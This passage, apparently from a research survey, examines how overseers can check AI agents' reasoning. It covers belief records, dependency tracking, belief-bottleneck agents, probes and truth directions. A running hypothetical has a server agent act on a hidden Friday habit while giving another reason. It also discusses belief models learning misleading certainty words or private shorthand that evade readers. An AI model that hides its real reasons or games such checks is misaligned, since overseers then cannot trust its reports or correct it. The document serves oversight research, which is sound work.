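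| Test | Model alone | Retrieval | Verifier, structured updates | Verifier, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, first two edits | 0.127 | 0.356 | 0.544 | within 0.023 of structured |
| ReviseQA, all seven edits | 0.008 | 0.149 | 0.202 | within 0.020 of structured |
| MemoryAgentBench, one fact | 0.430 | 0.445 | 0.980 | 0.975 |
| MemoryAgentBench, chain of facts | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.735 | 0.740 |
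| BEAM, all questions | 0.213 | 0.306 | not available | 0.323 |

The first four rows are for Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model to answer the questions, and the MemoryAgentBench rows cover the two shorter streams of facts. The BEAM row pools results from five models. Stronger models also gained from the program, but less. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o scored 0.476 alone and 0.628 with structured updates after two edits. After seven edits, it scored 0.161 alone and 0.348 with structured updates. All five models are several generations old, and newer ones might need less help.

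On MemoryAgentBench, removing outdated facts explains the program's improvement on single facts, and better search explains most of its improvement on chains. In a control run, He and colleagues kept the ordinary retrieval method but let it search only the records in good standing. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy on single facts from 0.708 to 0.980, but on chains only from 0.065 to 0.228. The full program scored 0.715 on chains because it also searches by following links from the people and places named in the question.

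On BEAM, the program helped only with questions for which a later statement had revised part of the evidence. Its average score on those questions was 0.249, compared with 0.202 for retrieval. When the evidence had not been revised, the program scored 0.347 and retrieval scored 0.353.

The interpreter was almost perfect when the text stated its changes plainly. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o issued a removal at 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that removed a premise the conclusion depended on. On the two shorter streams of MemoryAgentBench, the map it built overlapped with the correct one at 1.000 and 0.989, where 1 means identical. Natural conversation was much harder. He et al. wrote a 13-turn discussion in which three engineers trace a system failure, and counted how often a model chose exactly the right operations for a turn. Given definitions of the operations, GPT-4o scored 40% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored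 54%. When the models could also see the current state of the map, they scored 52% and 63%. At the four most important turns, where a claim lost its standing or a new possibility came up, they scored 50% and 30%. These percentages give no credit for partly correct answers and come from a single conversation, but an overseer would want to know which turns the interpreter had misread.

None of these figures measures how well the interpreter identifies the reasons for a claim in ordinary conversation. To test the reverse search, He and colleagues supplied the correct links. The search then found exactly the right dependents in all 64 cases from a set of investigation files. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read the relevant chain of evidence, and 61 when it read the whole file. Once somebody has written out the links, a capable model can follow them nearly as well as the engine, though far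 more slowly and without a guarantee that the answer is correct.

### When a link is missing

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often missing links lead to errors. They simulated an agent that publishes items such as software libraries and remembers which ones have passed verification. A library may rest on a model, which rests on a signing key. If the owner revokes the key, the library no longer passes, but the revocation notice mentions only the key. With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items invalidated by a failure further up the chain, even though every stored record had been true when the agent wrote it.

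The system Tether has a language model store the items that each verdict rests on. If any item later fails, or a newer version appears, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and has to check again. The rate of unsafe publication fell to 0.3% when the user stated the dependencies alongside the verdicts. When the user mentioned them in an earlier session, the language model recorded 84% of the links and the rate was 9.4%. When the user mentioned them in a later session, it recorded 66% and the rate was 22.1%. Across these timings, the agent published 1 of 370 failing items whose chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 with a link missing.

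The server agent's record could fail in the same way. If the agent said on Tuesday that it assumed the two servers matched (A1), and on Friday that the upgrade would fail (B1), the interpreter might store both statements without the link between them. The overseer could then withdraw A1 and see no effect on B1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a similar design as a truth maintenance system for an agent's memory. However, they take the links from their benchmark's annotations and leave extracting them from text to future work.

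### Two reasons for the same decision

Even with every link in place, the check by He and colleagues can give the wrong result for the postponed upgrade. D has two independent reasons, B1 and B2. If the interpreter enters D as one record supported by both, the program requires both to stand. When the overseer withdraws A1, the program follows the links from D through B1 to A1, which no longer stands, and reports that D is ungrounded. But the engineer is still away, so the agent has a good reason to wait. De Kleer's system would label D {{A1}, {A2}}, meaning that either assumption is enough, while this check in effect treats the label as {{A1, A2}}.

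The support operation makes this more likely because it adds new evidence to the claim's existing supports, so each further reason for postponing becomes another condition that has to hold. The decisions with the most support are therefore the easiest to overturn.

The interpreter can fix this by entering the two arguments separately. The program keeps records with different identifiers apart even if they make the same claim, so the interpreter can create two "postpone" records, D1 based on B1 and D2 based on B2.

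| How the decision was entered | Friday | A1 withdrawn | A1 and A2 withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, resting on B1 and B2 | grounded | ungrounded | ungrounded |
| D1, resting on B1 | grounded | ungrounded | ungrounded |
| D2, resting on B2 | grounded | grounded | ungrounded |

This gives the right result as long as someone looks at D2. The program has to match a statement to a record before it starts the walk, and if it starts from D1, it will report that the decision has lost its support. A designer could have it try every record that makes the same claim and accept the decision if any of them passes. A false alarm like this is less dangerous for an overseer than a missed failure, but it could lead them to reverse a sound decision.

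Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, instead asks the model to list alternative sets of evidence for each item in its memory, each of which should be enough to support the item on its own. For D these would be {A1, O1} and {A2}. The opposite risk is then that the model lists a set as sufficient when it isn't. This often happened with summaries several sentences long, where the model listed evidence that supported one sentence and the program treated it as enough to keep the whole summary.

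### What the agent said and what the network computed

The main objection to these designs is that the map records stated reasons, and the reasons a language model states may differ from the computation that produced its decision. If the server agent postponed only out of a trained habit of delaying Friday requests, but gave B1 as its reason, the interpreter would store B1 with its links to A1 and O1, and the program would report that the decision is grounded.

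He and his colleagues chose to check the conversation because checking the network is much harder. They cite a proof that answering even a basic question about a simplified version of the networks behind language models can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For many purposes, the conversation is also the right thing to check. When the company confirms its plan for long-running documents, Alice's team should review its choice, whatever she was thinking when she made it. An overseer can likewise hold the server agent to its stated reason and ask for another if that reason fails.

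This is a good defence of the program as a check on commitments, but the overseer of the server agent also wants to know why the agent postponed. An agent with the Friday habit would answer each challenge with a new reason, and any reason that fitted the facts would pass the check. The gap between stated and actual reasons is narrower when the system has to use the record, as REFLEX does when it takes its answer from the graph. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (Sun, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes trials with the card game Hanabi, which suggest that a graph of beliefs matters more when it restricts an agent's choices than when it only appears in the prompt.

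Stated reasons can also be tested. Choudhary deleted the evidence a model had cited and asked it five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from what was left. For claims that two names refer to the same thing, the model's listed evidence correctly predicted the outcome in 68% of cases after one kind of deletion and 85% after another. For whole summaries, the figures were 33% and 36%, but they rose to 100% and 88% when the model listed evidence for each sentence separately. The first four figures each come from 6 to 26 cases. It seems safer to list evidence for each narrow claim, which favours a record like the server agent's over a paragraph of explanation.

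This audit might still miss the Friday habit, because the overseer shows the agent its earlier conclusion and asks whether it would reach that conclusion again. The agent might sensibly answer that it would go ahead with the upgrade even with all the evidence gone. To detect the habit, the overseer would have to delete the evidence, submit the request again on a Friday, and see whether the agent postpones the upgrade.

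## Agents that may act only on beliefs they have written down

The server agent with the Friday habit could postpone for one reason and state another because it could see the whole conversation when it acted. A designer can withhold most of that conversation by having the program call the language model twice at each step. In the belief call, the model reads the latest test result or calendar entry and rewrites its belief record. In the action call, it sees only the task instructions and the record, and chooses what to do. Anything the agent has learned on the job can therefore affect its choice only through the record. If the record doesn't mention the engineer's absence, the calendar cannot have influenced the choice.

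An overseer can also test which beliefs make the agent postpone by deleting B1, B2 or both, running the action call again several times, and seeing when the agent stops postponing. This works because the call's only input is the instructions and the record. With an ordinary agent, a deleted belief might remain elsewhere in the conversation.

Most agents aren't restricted to acting on beliefs they have written down. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the common practice of appending every action and observation to a growing history and leaving the model to infer the current situation without writing it down. Adding a written belief to the history doesn't ensure that the agent acts only on that belief. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes a probability and summaries of its evidence at every step, but it also keeps all its messages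 and produces the belief and the next action together, so it could choose the action directly from the history.

### Replacing the history with a belief state

An agent can discard its history and still choose equally well if its belief state is exact. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain this with the example of a robot in a large office building, where many corridors look alike and the robot sometimes moves too far or not at all. Their formal model, a partially observable Markov decision process, has sets of possible world states, actions and observations. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o. A reward function gives the value of each action in each state.

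The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state, and updates it after each action and observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

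In one example, four squares stand in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal but can't tell the other three squares apart. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, but before it observes anything, its probabilities of being in squares 1 to 4 are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It doesn't see the goal, which rules out square 3. Dividing the other probabilities by their sum gives the new belief state, 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, the belief state is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74.

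These four numbers can replace the record of both moves. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about the past would give the agent more information about where it is now or increase the reward it can expect. The most probable state alone would not be sufficient. A robot that is lost may do best to look for a landmark or ask for directions, but if it has recorded only its best guess, it cannot tell that it is lost.

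An exact belief state leaves out two things an overseer might need. The first is the model, T and O, which must describe the world correctly for the probabilities to be right. Someone who reads "0.74" cannot see the assumption that moves succeed nine times in ten. The second is the reasons for the probabilities. If the overseer learns that the sensor failed on the second move, the belief state doesn't show how to correct for it, whereas a truth maintenance system would have kept the link between the sensor reading and the beliefs based on it. The designer can fix this second omission by saving the full history for the overseer while withholding it from the agent.

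*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program to compute the exact probabilities and show them to a language model. One test is a standard puzzle with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one sound, the expected reward for opening the door that seems safe is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second sound that agrees with the first raises the probability of being right to 0.97 and the expected reward to about 6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one sound.

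Given the exact probabilities, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average and found the safe door in 38 of 40 games. When it kept its belief in free text, it never listened and succeeded in 32 games, the same as with no belief record. The test was small, and in a harder task with 64 possible states, the three agents' rewards were too close to tell apart. Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that their agent's choices depend on the past only through the belief state, but the proof doesn't apply if the designer shows the model the raw history.

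Their program needs a complete list of states and all the probabilities that connect them. A person can write these down for a problem with two doors but would struggle to do so for a company's servers. Other designers therefore have the model express its beliefs in ordinary language.

### Answering only from selected statements

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, which answered questions instead of acting. With each question, the system received a set of statements containing the information it needed to answer. One question was what would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport.

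A selection model reads the question and the statements but may output only labels, such as "sent 3". A program replaces the labels with the statements, so the model cannot add other facts. Here the model selects the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. An inference model, which never sees the question, concludes from these that an airport runway is a pathway for airplanes. The system adds this conclusion to its statements and repeats the process with the rule that more pathways usually mean less congestion. After every step, a model called the halter checks whether the newest conclusion settles the question. If it does, the halter picks the answer option that best matches that conclusion.

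To check whether the system used the statements it was given, Creswell and Shanahan replaced them with statements from an unrelated problem. It then answered 9.4% of questions correctly, down from 72.4% with the right statements. Two comparison systems, which had access to the question while they answered, still got 30% and 23% right, presumably from what they had learned in training or by luck. On problems that included irrelevant statements, one of the comparison systems made up facts 60% of the time, while Creswell and Shanahan's system never did.

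Creswell and Shanahan concede that the inference model may draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The selection model sees the question, so it could favour an answer from the start and pick statements that lead to it. The user would then get a sound argument for the answer, but not the reason the system gave it. The system also needs someone to supply the relevant statements, while an agent has to gather its own.

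### A step in a code-guessing game

ABBEL, the system by Lidayan and colleagues, uses the belief call and the action call described above. If π is the language model and "~" means "is sampled from", the two calls at step t are:

bₜ ~ π(· | p_I, bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, p_b)

aₜ ~ π(· | p_I, bₜ, p_a)

Here p_I is the task instructions, p_b is the request to update the belief, p_a is the request to act, and b, a and o are beliefs, actions and observations. Only the most recent action and observation enter the belief call, and neither enters the action call. An ordinary agent instead samples its action from π(· | p_I, hₜ, p_a), where hₜ is the entire history.

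One of the test games was Mastermind, in which the agent has to find a secret four-digit code. After each guess, it learns how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. In one game the secret was 4518. By the fifth step, the model DeepSeek R1 had narrowed the possibilities in its written belief to twelve codes, all beginning with 45. It guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and the remaining one was not in the code. Of the twelve codes, only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit this feedback.

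While updating its belief, R1 cited feedback on an earlier guess that it had never made, and so ruled out the true code. It kept only 4527 and 4537 as possible codes. The new belief stated that 1 and 8 were not in the code but included no source for this. An overseer could use the record to predict the next guess correctly and for the right reason. To find out why R1 had excluded 8, though, they would need its reasoning from the belief call, which the agent itself no longer had.

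Lidayan and colleagues found that false beliefs came mainly from invented memories like this one and from mistakes in reasoning about new observations. Once an error entered the record, it carried over to later steps. The models usually corrected it when an observation contradicted it, but by then they had wasted turns. An agent with the full history can notice such a mistake earlier and work out the correct belief from the beginning.

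Across five games and conversations, with 40 tasks in each, replacing the full history with the model's written beliefs lowered success rates by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models given both generally did better than those given only the beliefs, which suggests that the beliefs left out something useful. All three models are now old. The most capable of them lost the least, so current models might lose less.

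Even a false belief can be useful to an overseer who can easily read it. In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat", R1's record after 15 questions listed as confirmed that the item was a strapless bridal garment. Anyone who knew the answer could have seen that the next question would be wasted. By contrast, Gemini's record for its own game listed the answer to every question and grew longer than the history it was supposed to condense.

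The experiments also showed that when R1 had its history as well as a written belief, it often ignored the belief and worked out the situation from scratch. This is good evidence for the bottleneck, because an overseer who relied on the written belief would have been relying on something the agent had ignored.

### Rewarding good beliefs in training

A reward at the end of a game gives little information about which of a model's beliefs was at fault. Lidayan and colleagues therefore graded the beliefs themselves. At each step of a training game, the model writes more than one version of its updated belief from the same input, a grader scores the versions, and training makes the better ones more likely. Once a belief scores badly, the grader stops scoring that game, so that the model isn't penalised for mistakes carried over from earlier beliefs.

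In Combination Lock, a game with three-character codes, the grader works out which characters are still possible in each position. A belief scores 1 if it implies exactly the same possibilities and 0 otherwise. No such answer key exists for ColBench, where the agent questions a simulated user and then writes a piece of software. There, the grade is

f(bₜ₊₁) = log π(oₜ | p_I, bₜ, aₜ, bₜ₊₁),

which is high if the model could reconstruct the user's last reply from the new belief together with the old belief and its own question. A belief earns a good grade by retaining what the user said.

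| Task and model | Measure | Full history | Beliefs only, ungraded | Beliefs only, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination Lock, Qwen2.5-7B | wrong guesses per game | 9.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Combination Lock, Qwen2.5-14B | wrong guesses per game | 8.3 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| ColBench, Qwen2.5-7B | share of software tests passed | 0.519 | 0.455 | 0.479 |

All the agents in the table were trained on the task, and fewer wrong guesses are better. Grading closed the gap in Combination Lock, where the grader had access to the correct belief, and narrowed it in ColBench, where it didn't. Real work is more like ColBench in this respect.

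Lidayan and colleagues also tried to shorten the beliefs by penalising the length of the longest one in each episode. On sets of 16 factual questions, the penalised agent answered 3.45 correctly on average. An agent with the full history answered 3.63 correctly but needed 13 times as much memory. A short record has less room for sources, though, and without them mistakes are hard to trace. In one sample, the question was about a building at 200 West Street, but the belief contained an answer about 110 West 7th Street.

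### Attaching a degree of certainty to each claim

ABBEL lets the model write its beliefs in any form and doesn't require it to mention doubt. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) requires a list of single claims, each with a term for how certain the claim is. The scale runs from "confirmed" through "almost certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely" and "doubtful" to "unknown". In a text adventure, for example, an agent in a pantry with a closed door records that an exit to the south is "possible". After the agent opens the door, the exit becomes "confirmed".

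Singh and colleagues divide the work between two models and train them together. The belief model receives the goal, the previous beliefs and the new observation, and writes the new beliefs. It may not include plans or intentions. The action model then chooses what to do. It learns only from whether the agent completes the task, while the belief model's reward has several parts:

R = format × ¼ (tracking + correctness + diversity + success)

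The format term is close to 1 for a valid list and 0 for an invalid one, which cancels everything else. Another language model judges tracking by counting the new facts that the beliefs include or miss, and the old claims that the observation has made false. If the belief model records three of four new facts and leaves one outdated claim in a list of ten, it scores ¾ × (1 − 1/10) = 0.675. For correctness, the judge compares each claim with the true state of the game and gives half marks for a true claim with a badly chosen certainty word. Diversity is highest when the claims are spread evenly over the seven certainty words. Success depends on whether the agent completes the task, with less credit for later steps.

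Singh and colleagues trained the agents on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Trained to act on the full history | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE with only "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with a belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
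| Agent-BRACE with the belief model left fixed while the action model trains | 51.3 | 56.7 |

With these small models, an agent that acts on written beliefs can outperform one with the full history, but not on every task. On the cooking games, the Qwen3-4B agent with the full history succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for Agent-BRACE. The finer scale of certainty helped both models, so the action model seems to make some use of the words for certainty.

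It is less clear whether a reader can take the words at face value. To measure this, Singh and colleagues assigned each word a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" to 0 for "unknown", and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true and 0 if not). The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14, while the share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%. Giving every claim a probability of one half would score 0.25, which is better than both of these scores, although the paper describes its result as better than chance.

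The choice of 0 for "unknown" accounts for some of this. The instructions to the belief model define "unknown" as having no evidence, which is different from being sure that a claim is false. Claims with this label were true 68% of the time in the early steps and 54% in the later ones, and each true one counted as an error of 1, the maximum, in the average. The labels at the other end of the scale were reliable, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims being true. In between, the model was too cautious. Singh and colleagues report, for example, that "possible" claims were true 84% of the time. An overseer could therefore trust "confirmed" but would think many of the other claims less likely to be true than they are. These figures come from the same judge model that graded the beliefs in training, so they may make the agent look better than it is.

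### What can still bypass the record

The bottleneck restricts only what the agent has learned since it started the task, because both calls also use what the model learned in training. Some models playing ABBEL's games assumed, without being told, that a secret code could not contain the same character twice. An assumption like this can affect every belief in the record without being recorded itself.

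The Friday habit would be easier to catch than before if it operates in the action call. The day of the week would then have to appear in the instructions or the record, and an overseer could delete it and see whether the agent still postpones. But the habit might instead operate in the belief call, by making the model write more pessimistic beliefs about any request dated Friday. The agent would then write B1 and postpone because of it. Deleting B1 would change the decision, so the overseer would conclude that the test result caused the postponement. To find the habit, the overseer would have to rerun the belief call with a different date.

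Agent-BRACE leaves more room for actions that its written beliefs don't explain, because its action model sees the latest observation as well as the beliefs. In one cooking game, the agent had just picked up an apple and was carrying a knife, a sliced potato and an unread cookbook. According to its beliefs, the required preparation of the apple was unknown because it had not yet read the cookbook. It then sliced the apple. Someone who saw only the beliefs would have expected it to read the cookbook first. The observation also listed the sliced potato, so the action model may have copied that preparation, or it may have followed a habit from training. In ABBEL, a new observation cannot influence the action directly, because only the belief call receives it.

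The bottleneck also cannot make an agent use everything in its record. Lidayan and colleagues give an example of R1's reasoning in the word-guessing game Wordle. R1 had written that the fifth letter was N and that H and V were ruled out, but when choosing its next guess, it treated the fifth letter as unknown and listed H and V as possible. So if the server agent's record contains both B1 and B2, the overseer knows that the calendar could have affected the decision, but not whether it did. Researchers have tested more directly whether agents use their notes by changing the notes and watching what the agents do.

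Training for success doesn't determine what the words mean either. If the belief model writes "possible" for things that are usually true, the action model can learn to treat "possible" as good enough to act on. The pair can then do well while misleading anyone who reads the word in its ordinary sense. The diversity reward may encourage this, since a belief model that has directly observed everything on its list scores higher if it doesn't call all of it "confirmed". Rewarding accuracy also had only a small effect on average success. When Singh and colleagues removed the rewards for tracking and correctness but kept the others, the Qwen3-4B agent's average success rate fell by four points, to 75.3%, and its success rate on the cooking games rose from 69% to 82%.

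ColBench's grader carries a similar risk because the model that writes the belief also has to reconstruct the user's reply from it, so a private shorthand would score as well as plain English. Lidayan and colleagues found the beliefs they inspected easy to read, but a readable sentence may still affect the model differently than its reader expects. An overseer could check by replacing "possible" with "confirmed" in the record and running the action call again. If the agent takes the same action, it may treat the two words as equivalent, at least for that decision.

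## Reading beliefs from inside the network

Training can shape the record a system writes, just as it shapes any other output. The server agent might learn to write "possible" for things it treats as certain, or cite a test result when it based its decision on the day of the week. But the network computes its decision from its activations. If the agent postpones because it habitually does so on Fridays, the activations must carry the date from the request to the decision, whatever the agent writes. An overseer who could read them might therefore find what the written record omits or misstates.

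*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire and justifies each recommendation. The model could rely on a candidate's race while giving unrelated reasons. Researchers can draw out people's honest beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings, and they may not motivate it. However, researchers can see every number in the network, change any of them, and restart the model with no memory of the last attempt, none of which is possible with a human brain.

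### Chalmers's thought log

Engineers can already find many of the concepts that are active in a network, but Chalmers argues that a list of concepts isn't enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even a complete statement isn't enough without the system's attitude toward it, such as belief or desire. If an overseer found "the upgrade will fail" in the server agent's activations, the agent might be predicting a failure, supposing one in order to plan for it, or trying to cause one.

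A thought log would list whole propositions, each with the system's attitude toward it. In Chalmers's chess example, the log contains the goal of winning the game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A separate program would derive these entries from the network's weights, activations and inputs and, where necessary, facts about its surroundings.

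The list could be endless, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent beliefs (those active at the time), logging only the most significant beliefs, or letting the reader search for beliefs of a certain kind. A log of occurrent beliefs would leave out the server agent's stored knowledge about databases until the agent used it. Such a log might be enough to explain the agent's decision on Friday, but not to predict its decision next week.

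Chalmers also proposes two extensions. Reason logging would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial part in forming it. Unlike a truth maintenance system, a reason log would link D to B1 only if B1 had helped to produce the decision. Mechanism logging would also record which parts of the network were responsible for each attitude, which would interest scientists more than ordinary readers. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades. Some philosophers doubt that a network has definite attitudes to log.

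### What a pattern represents

Someone filling in a thought log has to decide what each pattern of activations represents. Chalmers draws two tests from philosophical theories of mental content. Under the information test, a state represents what it reliably correlates with. For example, some neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a certain angle comes into view, so they represent such edges. Under the use test, what a state represents depends on what it causes. If amplifying a pattern makes a system seek out cats, that is evidence that the pattern represents cats.

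A pattern can meet one criterion, information or use, and fail the other. Suppose a pattern appears in the server agent whenever a test log reports a failure. The pattern carries information about the test, but if researchers erase it and the agent still postpones, the pattern may have had no effect on the decision. To conclude that, they would also have to erase the pattern for the engineer's absence, because either reason alone is enough for the agent to postpone. Chalmers notes that information works well as a criterion for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. Theorists increasingly combine the two criteria.

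### Causal tracing

Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. In the best-known experiment, which Chalmers discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. The model computes its answer in successive stages, called layers. Apart from the last step before the answer, activations in a middle layer mattered most. By adjusting the weights there, researchers could make the model answer "Rome" and advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

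However, the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, so the edit may have changed an association between words more than a belief about a building. Causal tracing also handles only one fact at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance. An overseer could use it to find where the server agent represents the engineer's absence, but would be unlikely to trace a Friday habit they didn't suspect.

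### Probes for single facts and whole propositions

To train a probe for A1, researchers would give the agent many descriptions of pairs of servers, some matching and some not, and save the activations from one layer. The probe never sees the descriptions. It learns from the activations and a label for each pair, and in its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for matching pairs and close to 0 for the rest. Researchers then try the probe on new descriptions. If it does well, the activations carry information about whether the servers match, but the agent may make no use of it.

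Experiments with the board game Othello tested both whether a network contained information about the board and whether it used that information. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves without showing it the board. They then trained probes to detect, for instance, a black tile on square e4. When they altered the activations so that the probe detected a white tile there, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers considers this much better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone. Friedman and Duede point out that classifying the squares as "mine" and "yours" gives very different results from classifying them as "black" and "white". Researchers could therefore miss something a network represents because they described it in the wrong terms.

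A separate probe for every statement would be impractical for a thought log. Jiahai Feng and colleagues instead built propositional probes from smaller parts. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third determines which name belongs with which country. The third works because activations for items that belong together share values in one part of the activation space. Together, the probes can extract a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a text about several people. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a later method that matched attributes such as "female" to the right person with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94 in two versions of a test.

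The server agent's overseer would need something similar to learn which of the two servers has the older database. But someone still has to choose the categories in advance, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

### Truth directions

A more ambitious probe would detect whether a model takes a statement to be true, whatever the statement is about. Researchers collect the model's activations for true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They then look for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which the two groups separate.

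Friedman and Duede recount an early failure. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it did not generalise to negated ones. Work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggests an explanation. They found two directions: g, which separates true from false sentences in general, and p, which reverses when a sentence is negated. The difference between true and false sentences is then g + p for affirmative sentences and g − p for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns roughly g + p, so its scores for true and false negated sentences differ by

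(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If g has length 1 and p has length 1.2, then |g|² − |p|² = 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, so the probe scores false negated sentences higher than true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences would cancel p and leave g.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that sufficiently large models have a truth direction that carries over from one set of statements to another. They could make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse, by shifting its activations along this direction. But Friedman and Duede doubt that such experiments show what the direction represents. Experts widely believe most of the sentences that researchers label as true, so a probe might have learned to detect expert opinion rather than truth.

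### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. The table follows Friedman and Duede's summary of them, with examples from the server agent.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, the representation is usually right | The agent represents two servers as matching mostly when they do match |
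| Coherence | The system's representations are logically consistent, or nearly so | The agent does not represent A1 and its negation as both true |
| Uniformity | The same kind of representation occurs across subjects | One truth direction works for servers and for engineers' calendars |
| Use | The representation helps to produce the system's output | Changing the representation of B1 can change the decision |

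A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Friedman and Duede think Marks and Tegmark's results support accuracy and uniformity, but cite an assessment that the evidence for use is unclear. An overseer most needs to establish use, because a representation that meets only the other three conditions could be irrelevant to the decision.

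Meeting all four may still not be enough to show belief. An agent that merely accepts A1 for practical purposes could have an accurate, coherent and widely used representation of it. Friedman and Duede would distinguish acceptance from belief by varying the stakes and the evidence and watching what the agent does. Probing a single situation cannot replace this test.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

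People have to label the examples used to train a truth probe, so the probe might learn what people would believe instead of what the model believes. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal states.

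The training examples must be cases where people know the answer. A reporter that translates what the AI knows will answer all of them correctly, but so will one that works out what a person watching the camera feed would believe. The two give different answers only when the camera is misleading, for example after a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the picture. People can't label such a case correctly unless they discover the theft.

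More careful labelling helps up to a point, but a reporter could also learn to imitate more careful people. Rewarding simplicity might worsen the problem, because if the AI represents the vault very differently from how we do, imitating a person could be simpler than translating its representation into ours.

The server agent's overseer could have this problem with A1. Suppose the company's inventory lists the two servers as identical, but the agent has inferred from error messages that they differ. A probe trained on labels taken from the inventory might indicate that the agent believes A1. The overseer would then mistake their own false belief for the agent's, in the kind of case that made them want to look inside the network.

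### Natural language autoencoders

Some instruments avoid such labels by learning to compress activations and restore them. A sparse autoencoder does this with a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Chalmers describes one with 34 million features, about 100 of which were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. An engineer could log such features without choosing them beforehand, but the log would mainly list concepts.

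Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, have since replaced the features with English text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbaliser receives the activations from one layer of the target model, at one word or part of a word, and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to reproduce the activations. Both begin as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it has to reproduce. If h is the original list of activations, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, the training minimises the average of

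‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the average activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

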